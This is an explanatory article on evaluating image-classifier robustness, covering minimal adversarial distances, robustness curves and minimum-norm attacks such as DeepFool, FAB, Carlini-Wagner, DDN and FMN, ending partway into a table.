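# Minimal adversarial distances and the CLEVER robustness score

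## What is a minimal adversarial distance, and why report it instead of accuracy at one radius?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary pictures, but researchers have known since about 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network give a different answer. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. Anyone who relies on a classifier in a setting where someone may tamper with the inputs, such as face recognition for logins, needs a measure of how easily a small change can alter the label.

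Most benchmarks fix a perturbation size, or radius, in advance and report robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change up to that size. Evaluators can instead measure how far each input must move before its label changes. They usually summarise these distances with a median or a curve.

### Scores, margins and norms

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes scores f_1(x) to f_K(x) and predicts the class c with the highest score. The margin over another class j is g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction changes from c when any of these margins falls below zero.

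The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes in each feature (each pixel, say), each raised to the power p. With p = 1 this is the total change over all features, with p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line length, and with p = infinity, the limiting case, it is the largest change in any single feature. Researchers also write p = 0 for the number of features that change, although this is not a true norm, since doubling a change doesn't double the count. Shifting every pixel of a 28 × 28 picture by 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, is a change of size 0.3 in the l-infinity norm, 8.4 in l2, about 235 in l1 and 784 in l0.

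The gradient of the margin also needs a norm. It lists how fast the margin rises or falls as each feature changes, and the larger it is, the more a change of a given size can lower the margin. If the change is measured in the lp norm, with p at least 1, the gradient is measured in the dual norm lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So l2 pairs with itself, and l1 pairs with l-infinity. An attacker with an l-infinity limit can move every feature at once, so the sizes of all the gradient's entries add up (an l1 norm), whereas an attacker with an l1 limit does best to put the whole change into the feature with the steepest effect (an l-infinity norm).

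A toy classifier has two features, x1 and x2, and two classes. The score for "cat" is 3·x1 + 4·x2 and the score for "dog" is always 2.1. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the cat score is 3.5, so the margin is 1.4, and the gradient of the margin is (3, 4). *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the exact distance to the decision boundary of a linear classifier as the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. Here that distance is 1.4/7 = 0.2 in the l-infinity norm, 1.4/5 = 0.28 in l2, and 1.4/4 = 0.35 in l1. Lowering both features by 0.2 gives a cat score of 3·0.3 + 4·0.3 = 2.1, which ties with "dog", and lowering x2 alone by 0.35 gives the same tie. Any further decrease changes the prediction to "dog".

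### The minimal adversarial distance and its two bounds

The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that alters its predicted label. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines it formally as the smallest radius (strictly, the infimum) at which the ball around the input contains a point with a different label. In the toy example, a single division gives this distance. No such formula exists for a neural network, because the gradient differs from point to point and the boundary bends. Bastani and colleagues expressed the exact problem as a system of constraints, but solving that system is typically intractable, so they instead searched a small region around the input where the network is linear.

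In practice, evaluators mostly work with bounds on the minimal adversarial distance. Suppose an attack, meaning a search procedure for adversarial examples, changes a classifier's label for a picture from 7 to 1 with a change of size 0.5. The picture's minimal adversarial distance is then at most 0.5, but it could be smaller, since a better attack might have needed only 0.2. The attack distance is the size of the smallest adversarial change that an attack found. It is never below the minimal distance, so any successful attack gives an upper bound, however crude its search.

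Showing that a model is safe up to some radius requires a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. A promise that no change smaller than 0.3 will fool the model covers infinitely many points, so a thousand failed attacks do not prove it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define a lower bound as a size up to which no perturbed input is adversarial. They note that it is hard to find, whereas any attack gives an upper bound. A lower bound backed by a proof is called certified. The CLEVER score, proposed in the same paper, is an attempt to estimate a lower bound from sampled gradients.

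The gap between a lower bound on the minimal distance and the distance that attacks find can be wide. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, whose structure allows a lower bound to be derived for each picture. In the l2 norm, the lower bounds averaged 0.69, while the median distance over all the attacks was 2.3. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, but the true minimal distance for a typical picture could lie anywhere in a broad range. Even the 0.69 assumes that the optimiser found a global minimum.

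Upper bounds can be just as loose. Schott and colleagues also tested a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained, meaning that they trained it on adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. DeepFool, an attack that follows gradients, gave a median l2 distance of 9.0. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, gave 1.4. An evaluator using only DeepFool would have overstated the median more than sixfold. Schott and colleagues therefore ran many attacks and kept the smallest distance found for each picture.

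Measured robust accuracy can also err in only one direction, too high, because an input counts as correct when the attack fails, even if an adversarial example exists. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes this point about AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. Stronger attacks may yet be found, and they would show that the true robust accuracy is lower.

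One cause of such failures is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. The gradients may, for example, be close to zero, be very noisy or point away from the nearest adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why defences that appear effective end up broken.

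### From distances to a robustness curve

Once every test input has a minimal adversarial distance, we can find robust accuracy at any radius by counting. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the height of the robustness curve at radius ε as the share of inputs whose minimal adversarial distance exceeds ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as the radius grows. A curve computed from the distances that attacks find lies on or above the true curve, and further searching can only lower it.

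Evaluators set the distance to zero if the model already gets the input wrong, and to infinity if the model is right and the attack finds nothing. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, set out both rules, as do Schott and colleagues. The zero departs a little from the definition above, because a 7 that the model classifies as a 1 is still some positive distance from the nearest decision boundary. Evaluators use zero because robust accuracy is based on the true label. Göpfert and colleagues draw separate curves for departures from the true label and departures from the model's own prediction.

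A single failed attack makes the mean distance infinite, and leaving out the failures means averaging only over the inputs that the attack fooled. The median is less sensitive to failures, but it too becomes infinite when the attack fails on more than half of the inputs. An infinite median does not necessarily mean that the model is strong, because the attack may be weak. Saralajew and colleagues ran a simple one-step gradient attack on Madry's network and found an infinite median and 96% accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.5. Other attacks lowered the median to 1.5 and the accuracy at that radius to 52%.

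The median can also be read off the curve, as the radius at which half the inputs are fooled, counting those the model got wrong from the start. The mean equals the whole area under the curve.

### Two models with the same mean

These summaries can disagree. Suppose that, on five inputs, model A has minimal adversarial distances of 0.1, 0.1, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and model B has 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Both means are 0.7. A is more robust by the median, which is 1.0 for A and 0.7 for B. At a radius of 0.5, however, A is robust on only three of the five inputs, while B is robust on all of them.

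| Radius | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0% |
| 1.15 | 20% | 0% |

These figures are all correct. Model A is very fragile on two inputs and robust on the other three, while B is moderately robust on all five. B's curve is higher between 0.1 and 0.6, and A's is higher from 0.7 to 1.2. The two areas between the curves are equal, so the means agree. Scionis and colleagues likewise caution that the area under the curve averages over the whole range, so it doesn't show whether a model is robust to small changes or large ones.

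A similar reversal occurred on MNIST. In the l-infinity norm, Schott and colleagues measured a median attack distance of 0.34 for Madry's network and 0.44 for one of their own models. But at the customary radius of 0.3, Madry's network had the higher robust accuracy, 88% compared with 77%. Madry and colleagues had trained their network for that radius, and Schott and colleagues note that a radius of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their own model.

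### The case for distances

The main advantage of reporting a minimal adversarial distance is that nobody has to choose a radius. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) showed that this choice can change which network ranks as most robust. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, by four methods meant to make them robust. The network with adversarial training ranked first at an l-infinity radius of 1/255 (one step on the usual 8-bit colour scale), with 62% robust accuracy, but last at 8/255, with 8%. A network trained with a different robust loss rose from third place to first over the same range, although its robust accuracy fell from 57% to 27%. Researchers routinely use radii of this order for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two sets of radii with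 no member in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second.

Reporting results for only one radius was common in 2019 and 2020. Risse and colleagues collected 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in those years, and 12 of them did this. They also could not find reasons in the literature for the radii that had become standard.

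The rankings of newer models also depend on the radius. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack at ten different l2 radii, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under the l-infinity norm, all ten of their models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, moved by at least two. Standard rankings still have some value, since in the l-infinity norm they observed just one pair of models that changed order only beyond the standard radius. But readers cannot tell from accuracies at one radius which pairs keep their order at others.

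Distances also give a number for every input, so an evaluator can pick out the fragile ones, such as the two at 0.1 in model A. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, needs to run only once to give the accuracy at any radius.

Minimal adversarial distances still depend on the choice of norm. This hardly matters for linear classifiers, since Göpfert and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the robustness curve. With a curved decision boundary, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. When they placed points at the same l2 distance from a parabola, the points' l1 and l-infinity distances varied. In practice, Madry's MNIST network was hard to fool in the l-infinity norm, but in Schott and colleagues'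 tests, changing a median of four pixels was enough to fool it, compared with nine for an ordinary network with no defence.

### The case for a fixed radius

Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular radius. The radius and the norm together form a threat model, a statement of which changes the classifier has to withstand. If there is good reason to think that an attacker can alter inputs by at most 0.5, then B is the better of the two models above, and A's higher median doesn't matter. Bastani and colleagues made a similar argument. They proposed two statistics, the share of inputs with an adversarial example within the radius and the mean minimal distance for those inputs, and considered the share usually more important. In their view, a model's robustness beyond the radius does not matter. At radius 0.5, the share for A is 40% and the mean distance is 0.1, while the share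 for B is zero.

This argument depends on having a good reason for the radius, and a customary value with no rationale does not describe a threat. Developers may also train towards the chosen radius. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of some models bent at about the radius used in training, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends both stating a precise threat model and plotting attack success against perturbation size until the attack succeeds on every input.

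The other argument for using a fixed radius is that it can take less computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes minimum-norm attacks from fixed-budget attacks, which look for misclassification within a given perturbation size. At a fixed radius, the evaluator can stop working on an input after finding any label change inside the ball. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries (forward or backward passes through the model) at the standard l-infinity radius. The low figure came from a model with no robustness left at that radius. Their own sets of minimum-norm attacks had budgets of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Even with the largest budget, these attacks matched or beat AutoAttack at that radius on only 5 of the 13 models, although the average difference was only 0.2 percentage points.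 Evaluators who want the whole curve lose the saving, because they have to run AutoAttack again at each new radius.

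## How do DeepFool, fast minimum-norm and similar attacks search for the smallest perturbation?

A search for the smallest adversarial perturbation has to change the label while keeping the perturbation small. For a linear classifier, one formula gives the solution. Many attacks on neural networks reuse that formula in some way, and they differ in how they handle a curved decision boundary.

### The exact distance for a linear classifier

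A linear classifier with two classes has a margin f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. A change r turns the margin into f(x) + w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Hölder's inequality gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where ‖r‖_p is the size of r and q is the dual of p. Any change that reaches the boundary therefore has a size of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. Some change of exactly that size always reaches the boundary, which proves the distance formula used in the cat-and-dog example.

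In l2, the smallest change is parallel to the weight vector w and equals r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂². With the margin of 1.4 and the gradient of (3, 4) from that example, r is −1.4·(3, 4)/25, or (−0.168, −0.224), which has length 0.28.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the minimal distance is the distance to the nearest one. This may not be the boundary of the class with the second-highest score. If a rival's score is 1 below the top score and the gradient of the margin has norm 1, its boundary is at distance 1. If another rival's score is 2 below the top score but the gradient has norm 4, its boundary is at distance 0.5.

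### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the linear formula to networks by using it again and again. Their attack works as follows:

1. Compute the class scores and their gradients at the current point, and treat the network as linear there.
2. For each rival class, divide the absolute value of the margin by the dual norm of its gradient, and choose the class with the smallest result.
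3. Move to that class's estimated boundary by the smallest change that the linear formula allows.
4. If the label is still the original one, go back to step 1 from the new point.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02, so that it overshoots the boundary slightly.

A classifier with one feature and the margin f(x) = x² − 1 shows why the overshoot is necessary. At x = 3 the margin is positive and the nearest boundary is at x = 1, so the minimal adversarial distance is 2. The margin there is 8 and its slope is 6, so DeepFool moves x by 8/6, to 1.667. The next two steps take it to 1.133 and 1.008. In one dimension these steps are Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. On this curve they approach 1 but never pass it, so the label never changes without the overshoot. After three steps the total change is 1.992. The overshoot multiplies this by 1.02, giving 2.032, which puts x across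 the boundary at 0.968 and makes the attack distance 1.6% larger than the minimum.

DeepFool's error can be much larger from a poor starting point. At x = 0.1 the margin is −0.99 and the slope is only 0.2, so the linear estimate puts the boundary 4.95 away. DeepFool moves to x = 5.05, where the label is different, and stops, even though the boundary at x = 1 was only 0.9 away from the start.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported relative distances. They divided the norm of each perturbation by the norm of the image and averaged the results over the test set, so a value of 0.02 means that the perturbation's norm was, on average, 2% of the image's norm. This makes it easier to compare datasets with images of different sizes. But the same perturbation has a larger relative distance on a mostly dark image, because the image's norm is small, and a reader can't convert the average back into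 an absolute distance.

| Network and data | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported |

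These are relative l2 distances. L-BFGS, the oldest of the three attacks, solves a series of optimisation problems. Its distances were close to DeepFool's, but it took more than 4 seconds per image on the first network, compared with 0.11 seconds for DeepFool. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool adapts to each image. The method also suits the l-infinity norm better than l2, and its l-infinity perturbations were only two to three times the size of DeepFool's.

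The quality of the attack also affected their conclusions about training. They trained the Network in Network model further on adversarial examples and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the gain and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra pass through the data.

### Why DeepFool can miss the nearest point

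With two or more features, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and finding any point on it is easier than finding the point nearest the input. Each step of DeepFool takes the shortest estimated route to the boundary from the current point, and later steps do not account for where the original input was. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that this greedy method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations.

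Suppose the margin is f = x2 − x1², so the boundary is a parabola, and the input is (0.5, 2). The margin there is 1.75 and its gradient is (−1, 1), so DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary as 1.75/√2, or 1.24. Its step ends at (1.375, 1.125), where the margin is −0.77. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops. But the nearest boundary point is close to (1.30, 1.69), only 0.86 from the input, so the attack distance is 44% too large even before DeepFool adds its overshoot.

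*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack designed to correct this. Like DeepFool, FAB estimates a flat boundary at the current point, but it projects both the current point and the original input onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, pushed slightly further to help it cross the boundary. The weight on the original input's projection is d/(d + d₀), up to a cap, where d is the distance from the current point to the estimated boundary and d₀ is the distance from the original input. This weight is small when the current point is close to the boundary, so the attack stays in the area where the flat estimate is accurate.

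Whenever FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there. At the end, it searches the straight line between the best adversarial example and the original input for the point where the label changes. In the parabola example, moving from DeepFool's end point straight back towards the original input until reaching the boundary cuts the distance from 1.24 to 0.93. Re-estimating the boundary at that point and projecting the original input onto the new estimate then gives 0.87, close to the true minimum of 0.86.

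FAB can still miss the nearest boundary point. At the input (0, 2), the gradient of the same margin has no horizontal component, so both attacks go straight down to (0, 0), a distance of 2. There are boundary points only 1.32 away on either side. Croce and Hein therefore added optional random restarts, each from a random point half as far from the input as the best adversarial example so far.

FAB also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 as part of its projection, whereas DeepFool projects first and then clips the values, which can move the point off the estimated boundary. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all of the network's scores by a constant doesn't change its result, because the margin and its gradient scale by the same factor. By contrast, the usual version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard fixed-budget attack, has a gradient that vanishes on correctly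 classified inputs if the scores are scaled up far enough. However, FAB needs gradients for every class at every step, which is slow with ImageNet's thousand classes.

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes SparseFool, another refinement of DeepFool, which searches for small l1 perturbations. SparseFool runs DeepFool to estimate the local shape of the decision boundary, then projects onto that estimate in the l1 norm while keeping the pixels within their limits.

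### Penalty methods: Carlini-Wagner and PDPGD

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used general-purpose optimisation in place of the linear formula. Their l2 attack minimises the sum

‖δ‖₂² + c · penalty(x + δ),

where δ is the change and c is a positive weight. The penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of a chosen target class, or zero once the target class has the highest score. Carlini and Wagner settled on it after testing seven candidates, and they found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which cannot leave that range, and searched over w. For a distance that doesn't depend on the target, they attacked each wrong class in turn and kept the smallest result.

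Choosing c is difficult. Suppose that, in the cat-and-dog example, an attacker moves a distance r straight against the gradient, which has length 5. The attack then minimises r² + c·max(1.4 − 5r, 0). With c = 0.05, the minimum is at r = 0.125, where the picture is still a cat. Once c reaches 0.112, the minimum is at r = 0.28, exactly on the boundary, and for a linear classifier any larger c gives the same answer. For a network, a larger c usually changes the answer, because a large c makes the first steps follow the direction in which the penalty falls fastest, almost regardless of the size of the change. The search then settles on an adversarial example farther from the original picture.

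Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that succeeds. When comparing penalties, they tried 20 values of c by binary search, running 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each. For 70% of images, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

A single value of c would not work for a whole test set. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000. The best value also tended to be higher for adversarially trained networks.

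Carlini and Wagner used different methods for the l-infinity and l0 norms. The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so gradient descent reduces that change, lets another grow, and ends up alternating between the two. They therefore replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes were below it. For l0, they ran the l2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixel that contributed least to the misclassification and keeping it fixed, until the attack could no longer find an adversarial example. The l2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with a mean size of 1.36 compared with 2.11 on MNIST, but it was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks.

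Matyasko and Chau's attack, PDPGD, keeps the penalty but avoids the repeated searches by updating the change and the penalty's weight together. They describe this as a game in which one player adjusts the change to lower the total and the other adjusts the weight to raise it. While the network still gives the right label, the second player gains by increasing the weight, which pushes the first towards the boundary. For norms that are not smooth, PDPGD alternates a gradient step on the penalty with a step that reduces the norm directly. In l0, it can also group a pixel's three colour values, so that it counts changed pixels instead of changed values.

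### Moving the radius: DDN and FMN

The remaining approach is to limit the size of the change and adjust that limit during the attack. Rony and colleagues did this in decoupled direction and norm (DDN). At each iteration, DDN takes a step that raises the network's loss, then rescales the whole change to length ε. If the current image is adversarial, ε shrinks by 5%; otherwise it grows by 5%. One shrinkage and one growth multiply ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so ε slowly decreases as the image moves back and forth across the decision boundary.

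DDN uses 5% because a hundred such reductions shrink the radius from ε = 1 to about 0.006, which is small enough to find a change of one grey level in one pixel (1/255). No smaller change is possible, since DDN rounds pixels to whole levels. On MNIST, DDN reached a median distance of 1.45 with 100 gradient computations, compared with 1.41 for the Carlini-Wagner attack with about 54,000. For 1,000 images, DDN took 1.5 seconds and the Carlini-Wagner attack took 857.

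DDN works only in l2. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to l0, l1 and l-infinity in the fast minimum-norm attack, FMN. The attack normally starts at the original input with ε = 0 and repeats the following steps, usually for a fixed number of iterations K:

1. Compute the margin of the true class over its strongest rival, and the gradient of that margin, at the current point.
2. Adjust ε. If the attack has not yet found any adversarial example, set ε to the size of the current change plus the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. If it has found one before but the current point is not adversarial, multiply ε by 1 + γ. If the current point is adversarial, record it if it is the closest so far, and multiply ε by 1 − γ, or set ε to the best distance so far if that is smaller.
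3. Divide the gradient by its l2 norm, multiply it by a step size α, and move the change that far in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Project the change back so that its size is at most ε, and clip any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.

In the second step, the linear distance formula lets ε grow quickly at the start, when the boundary may be far away. Later, ε oscillates around the attack's best estimate. Suppose the minimal distance is 2 and FMN has found an adversarial example at 2.1. With γ = 0.05, ε falls to 1.995. No adversarial example exists at that distance, so ε rises to about 2.095 at the next iteration.

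To make these swings die down, FMN reduces γ along a cosine curve,

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where k is the current iteration. With γ falling from 0.05 to 0.0001 over 1,000 iterations, its value is about 0.043 after 250 iterations, 0.025 after 500 and 0.0013 after 900. The step size α follows the same kind of curve. Early iterations therefore explore widely, and late ones make fine adjustments near the boundary.

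Besides the choice of norms, FMN differs from DDN in how it rescales the perturbation. DDN always rescales it to length exactly ε, while FMN shrinks it only if it is longer than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling hinders exploration in norms other than DDN's, especially those that favour changing few features. FMN also uses the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss, which flattens out when a network is very confident. It can also start from an image of another class, using a ten-step binary search to bring the starting point close to the boundary.

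### How the four norms differ

The norms differ mainly in the projection. The table shows how each projection alters a change of (0.5, 0.3, −0.1) to three features. The limit is 0.4, except in l0, where at most one feature can change.

| Norm | What the projection does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Cuts each feature's change to at most the limit | (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) |
| l2 | Shrinks the whole change in proportion | (0.34, 0.20, −0.07) |
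| l1 | Takes the same amount off every feature's change, stopping at zero | (0.3, 0.1, 0) |
| l0 | Keeps the largest changes and cancels the rest | (0.5, 0, 0) |

The l-infinity attack also needs larger steps. FMN divides the gradient by its l2 norm whichever norm the attack minimizes, so a step of size 1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, moves each pixel by only 1/28. Pintor and colleagues tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for l-infinity, and 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms.

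The l0 norm, which counts the changed features, is the hardest for gradient methods. The count jumps by 1 as soon as a feature changes and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient can't guide the search. *σ-zero* (Schönherr, 2024) presents an attack that replaces the count with a smooth function, which gradient descent can reduce. One such function is δ²/(δ² + σ) for each feature, where δ is the change in the feature and σ is a small positive number. It is zero when the feature has not changed and close to 1 when the change is large compared with the square root of σ. The attack also uses a projection that adapts during the search to balance misclassification against sparsity.

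### FMN's experiments

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. Six of the seven networks had some form of robust training. They compared FMN with the Carlini-Wagner attack, DDN, FAB and the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and follows the boundary towards the original. Each attack had about 1,000 queries per run.

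They tuned the attacks in two ways. In the more generous one, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image with different settings or starting points and kept the smallest distance. In the other, they used the single setting that worked best over the whole dataset. The table gives median attack distances for Madry's MNIST network under both, with the best competing attack in each case.

| Norm | FMN, best setting per image | Best competitor | FMN, one setting for all | Best competitor |
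|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 9 | 8 (Brendel-Bethge) | 33 | 152 (Brendel-Bethge) |
| l1 | 2.95 | 3.08 (FAB) | 4.18 | 49.83 (Brendel-Bethge) |
| l2 | 1.23 | 1.34 (Brendel-Bethge) | 1.42 | 1.59 (FAB) |
| l-infinity | 0.339 | 0.330 (Brendel-Bethge) | 0.357 | 0.336 (Brendel-Bethge) |

The leading attacks performed similarly when each used its best setting for each image. When each had to use one setting for all images, FMN was far ahead in l0 and l1, mainly because the others got much worse. FMN also got worse, with its l0 median rising from 9 pixels to 33. If the networks are comparable, even 9 is a loose upper bound on the true median, because Schott and colleagues had already fooled the Madry network they tested with a median of only four pixels.

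On a fourth MNIST network, however, trained to have provable robustness in l-infinity, DDN found a smaller median l2 distance than FMN (0.79 versus 0.94). Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the inputs of such models may hinder FMN in its first steps.

"Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints" measured speed by counting the queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 queries. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, without a target class, FMN needed between 22 and 48 queries, depending on the norm. It needed more than 100 in 13 of the 56 combinations of network, norm and attack goal, most of which involved the two MNIST networks with l-infinity training. Because this measure compares an attack with its own final result, an attack that gets stuck early also looks fast. FMN was up to two or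 three times faster per query than the other attacks, except for DDN in l2, because it avoids the slow projections of FAB and Brendel-Bethge.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD at fixed radii on two ImageNet networks, giving each attack 1,000 queries per image. At an l2 radius of 0.15, FMN fooled the networks on about 66% of images and PGD on 61% to 62%. In l1, FMN led by 7 to 9 percentage points. In l-infinity, it led by 4 points on one network and tied on the other.

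### Getting a distance from a fixed-budget attack

An evaluator can also get a distance from PGD and other fixed-budget attacks by running them at several radii. The usual method is a binary search for each image, which lowers the radius when the attack succeeds and raises it when the attack fails. Carlini and Wagner searched over radii in a similar way to get distances from the fast gradient sign method.

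*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) applied binary search to APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and forms part of AutoAttack. The search started with the l-infinity range from 0 to 32/255 and halved it five times, which narrows the distance to within 1/255. On a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the median distance was 0.062 after each of the first three runs, fell to 0.054 after the fourth and stayed there after the fifth. An image with an attack distance just under 14/255 would produce this pattern, because the attack would succeed at 16/255, fail at 8/255 and 12/255, succeed at 14/255 and fail at 13/255.

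If an adversarial example exists at 8/255 but the attack misses it, such a search moves up to larger radii and does not return. The search is also slower, as its five runs took 18 to 20 seconds in total, while a tuned version of FMN took about 5 seconds and found a slightly smaller median distance of 0.053. A single run of APGD took about 4 seconds, so FMN is no faster for an evaluator who needs only one radius.

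### What tuning added

Mura and colleagues aimed to improve FMN by making its parts interchangeable. Their method, HO-FMN, combines three loss functions with four ways of choosing the steps, which gives 12 configurations for each model. They also replaced the l2 scaling of the gradient with one that suits the attack's norm. In l-infinity, the only norm they tested, this keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so plain gradient descent moves every pixel by the full step.

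For each configuration, they searched for good settings with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Each search had 32 trials. The first 8 were spread over the range of possible settings, and the other 24 were chosen using the model. Each trial ran FMN for 200 steps on a batch of 128 images, and the search minimised the median distance. One search took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 for a single run of the attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes more than 50 minutes per model, and the 5 seconds in the comparison with APGD exclude this time.

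They tested the result on 12 models with robust training, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, using 1,000 images not used in tuning. They measured robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On every model, the configuration that ranked first in tuning gave a lower figure than standard FMN, by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points. On six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, the top-ranked configuration was close to the original attack, with plain gradient descent and a cosine schedule. Its main difference was the loss, which divides the margin by a gap between the model's highest scores. This keeps the loss on a similar scale across models, which makes the step size easier to set.

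The advantage over APGD was smaller. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN found a lower robust accuracy than APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but this result compares the best of three HO-FMN configurations for each model with the better of two versions of APGD. With only the configuration that ranked first in tuning, HO-FMN found a lower robust accuracy on four models, the same on one and a higher one on four. On ImageNet, where they reported only that configuration, it found a lower robust accuracy on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

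## How close do attacks come to the true minimum?

An evaluator who has only an attack distance can't tell how far it lies above the minimal adversarial distance. Researchers can measure this gap for small networks, where they can compute the minimal distance exactly, but for large networks they can usually only compare attacks with each other.

### An exact test on a very small network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested the Carlini-Wagner attack on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. Its neurons were ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For such networks, the program Reluplex can take an image, a radius and a wrong label, and either find a point within that radius of the image that gets the label or prove that none exists.

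They used binary search to turn these answers into a distance. The search range initially ran from zero to the distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack had found. They lowered the upper end whenever Reluplex found an adversarial example within the tested distance, and raised the lower end whenever it proved that there was none. The search stopped when the two ends were within 0.001 of each other. This takes about six halvings from an l-infinity distance of 0.06, and about 13 from an l1 distance of 7.5. The l1 searches were also slower because Reluplex needed an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to handle absolute values.

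Carlini and colleagues searched for the closest adversarial example to each of 10 images with each of the 9 wrong labels, which gave 90 searches. The smallest of an image's nine distances is its minimal adversarial distance. They ran these searches in two norms, on the ordinary network and on a copy trained with Madry's adversarial method. The table covers only the searches that finished.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean attack distance | Mean exact distance | Mean improvement |
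|---|---|---|---|---|
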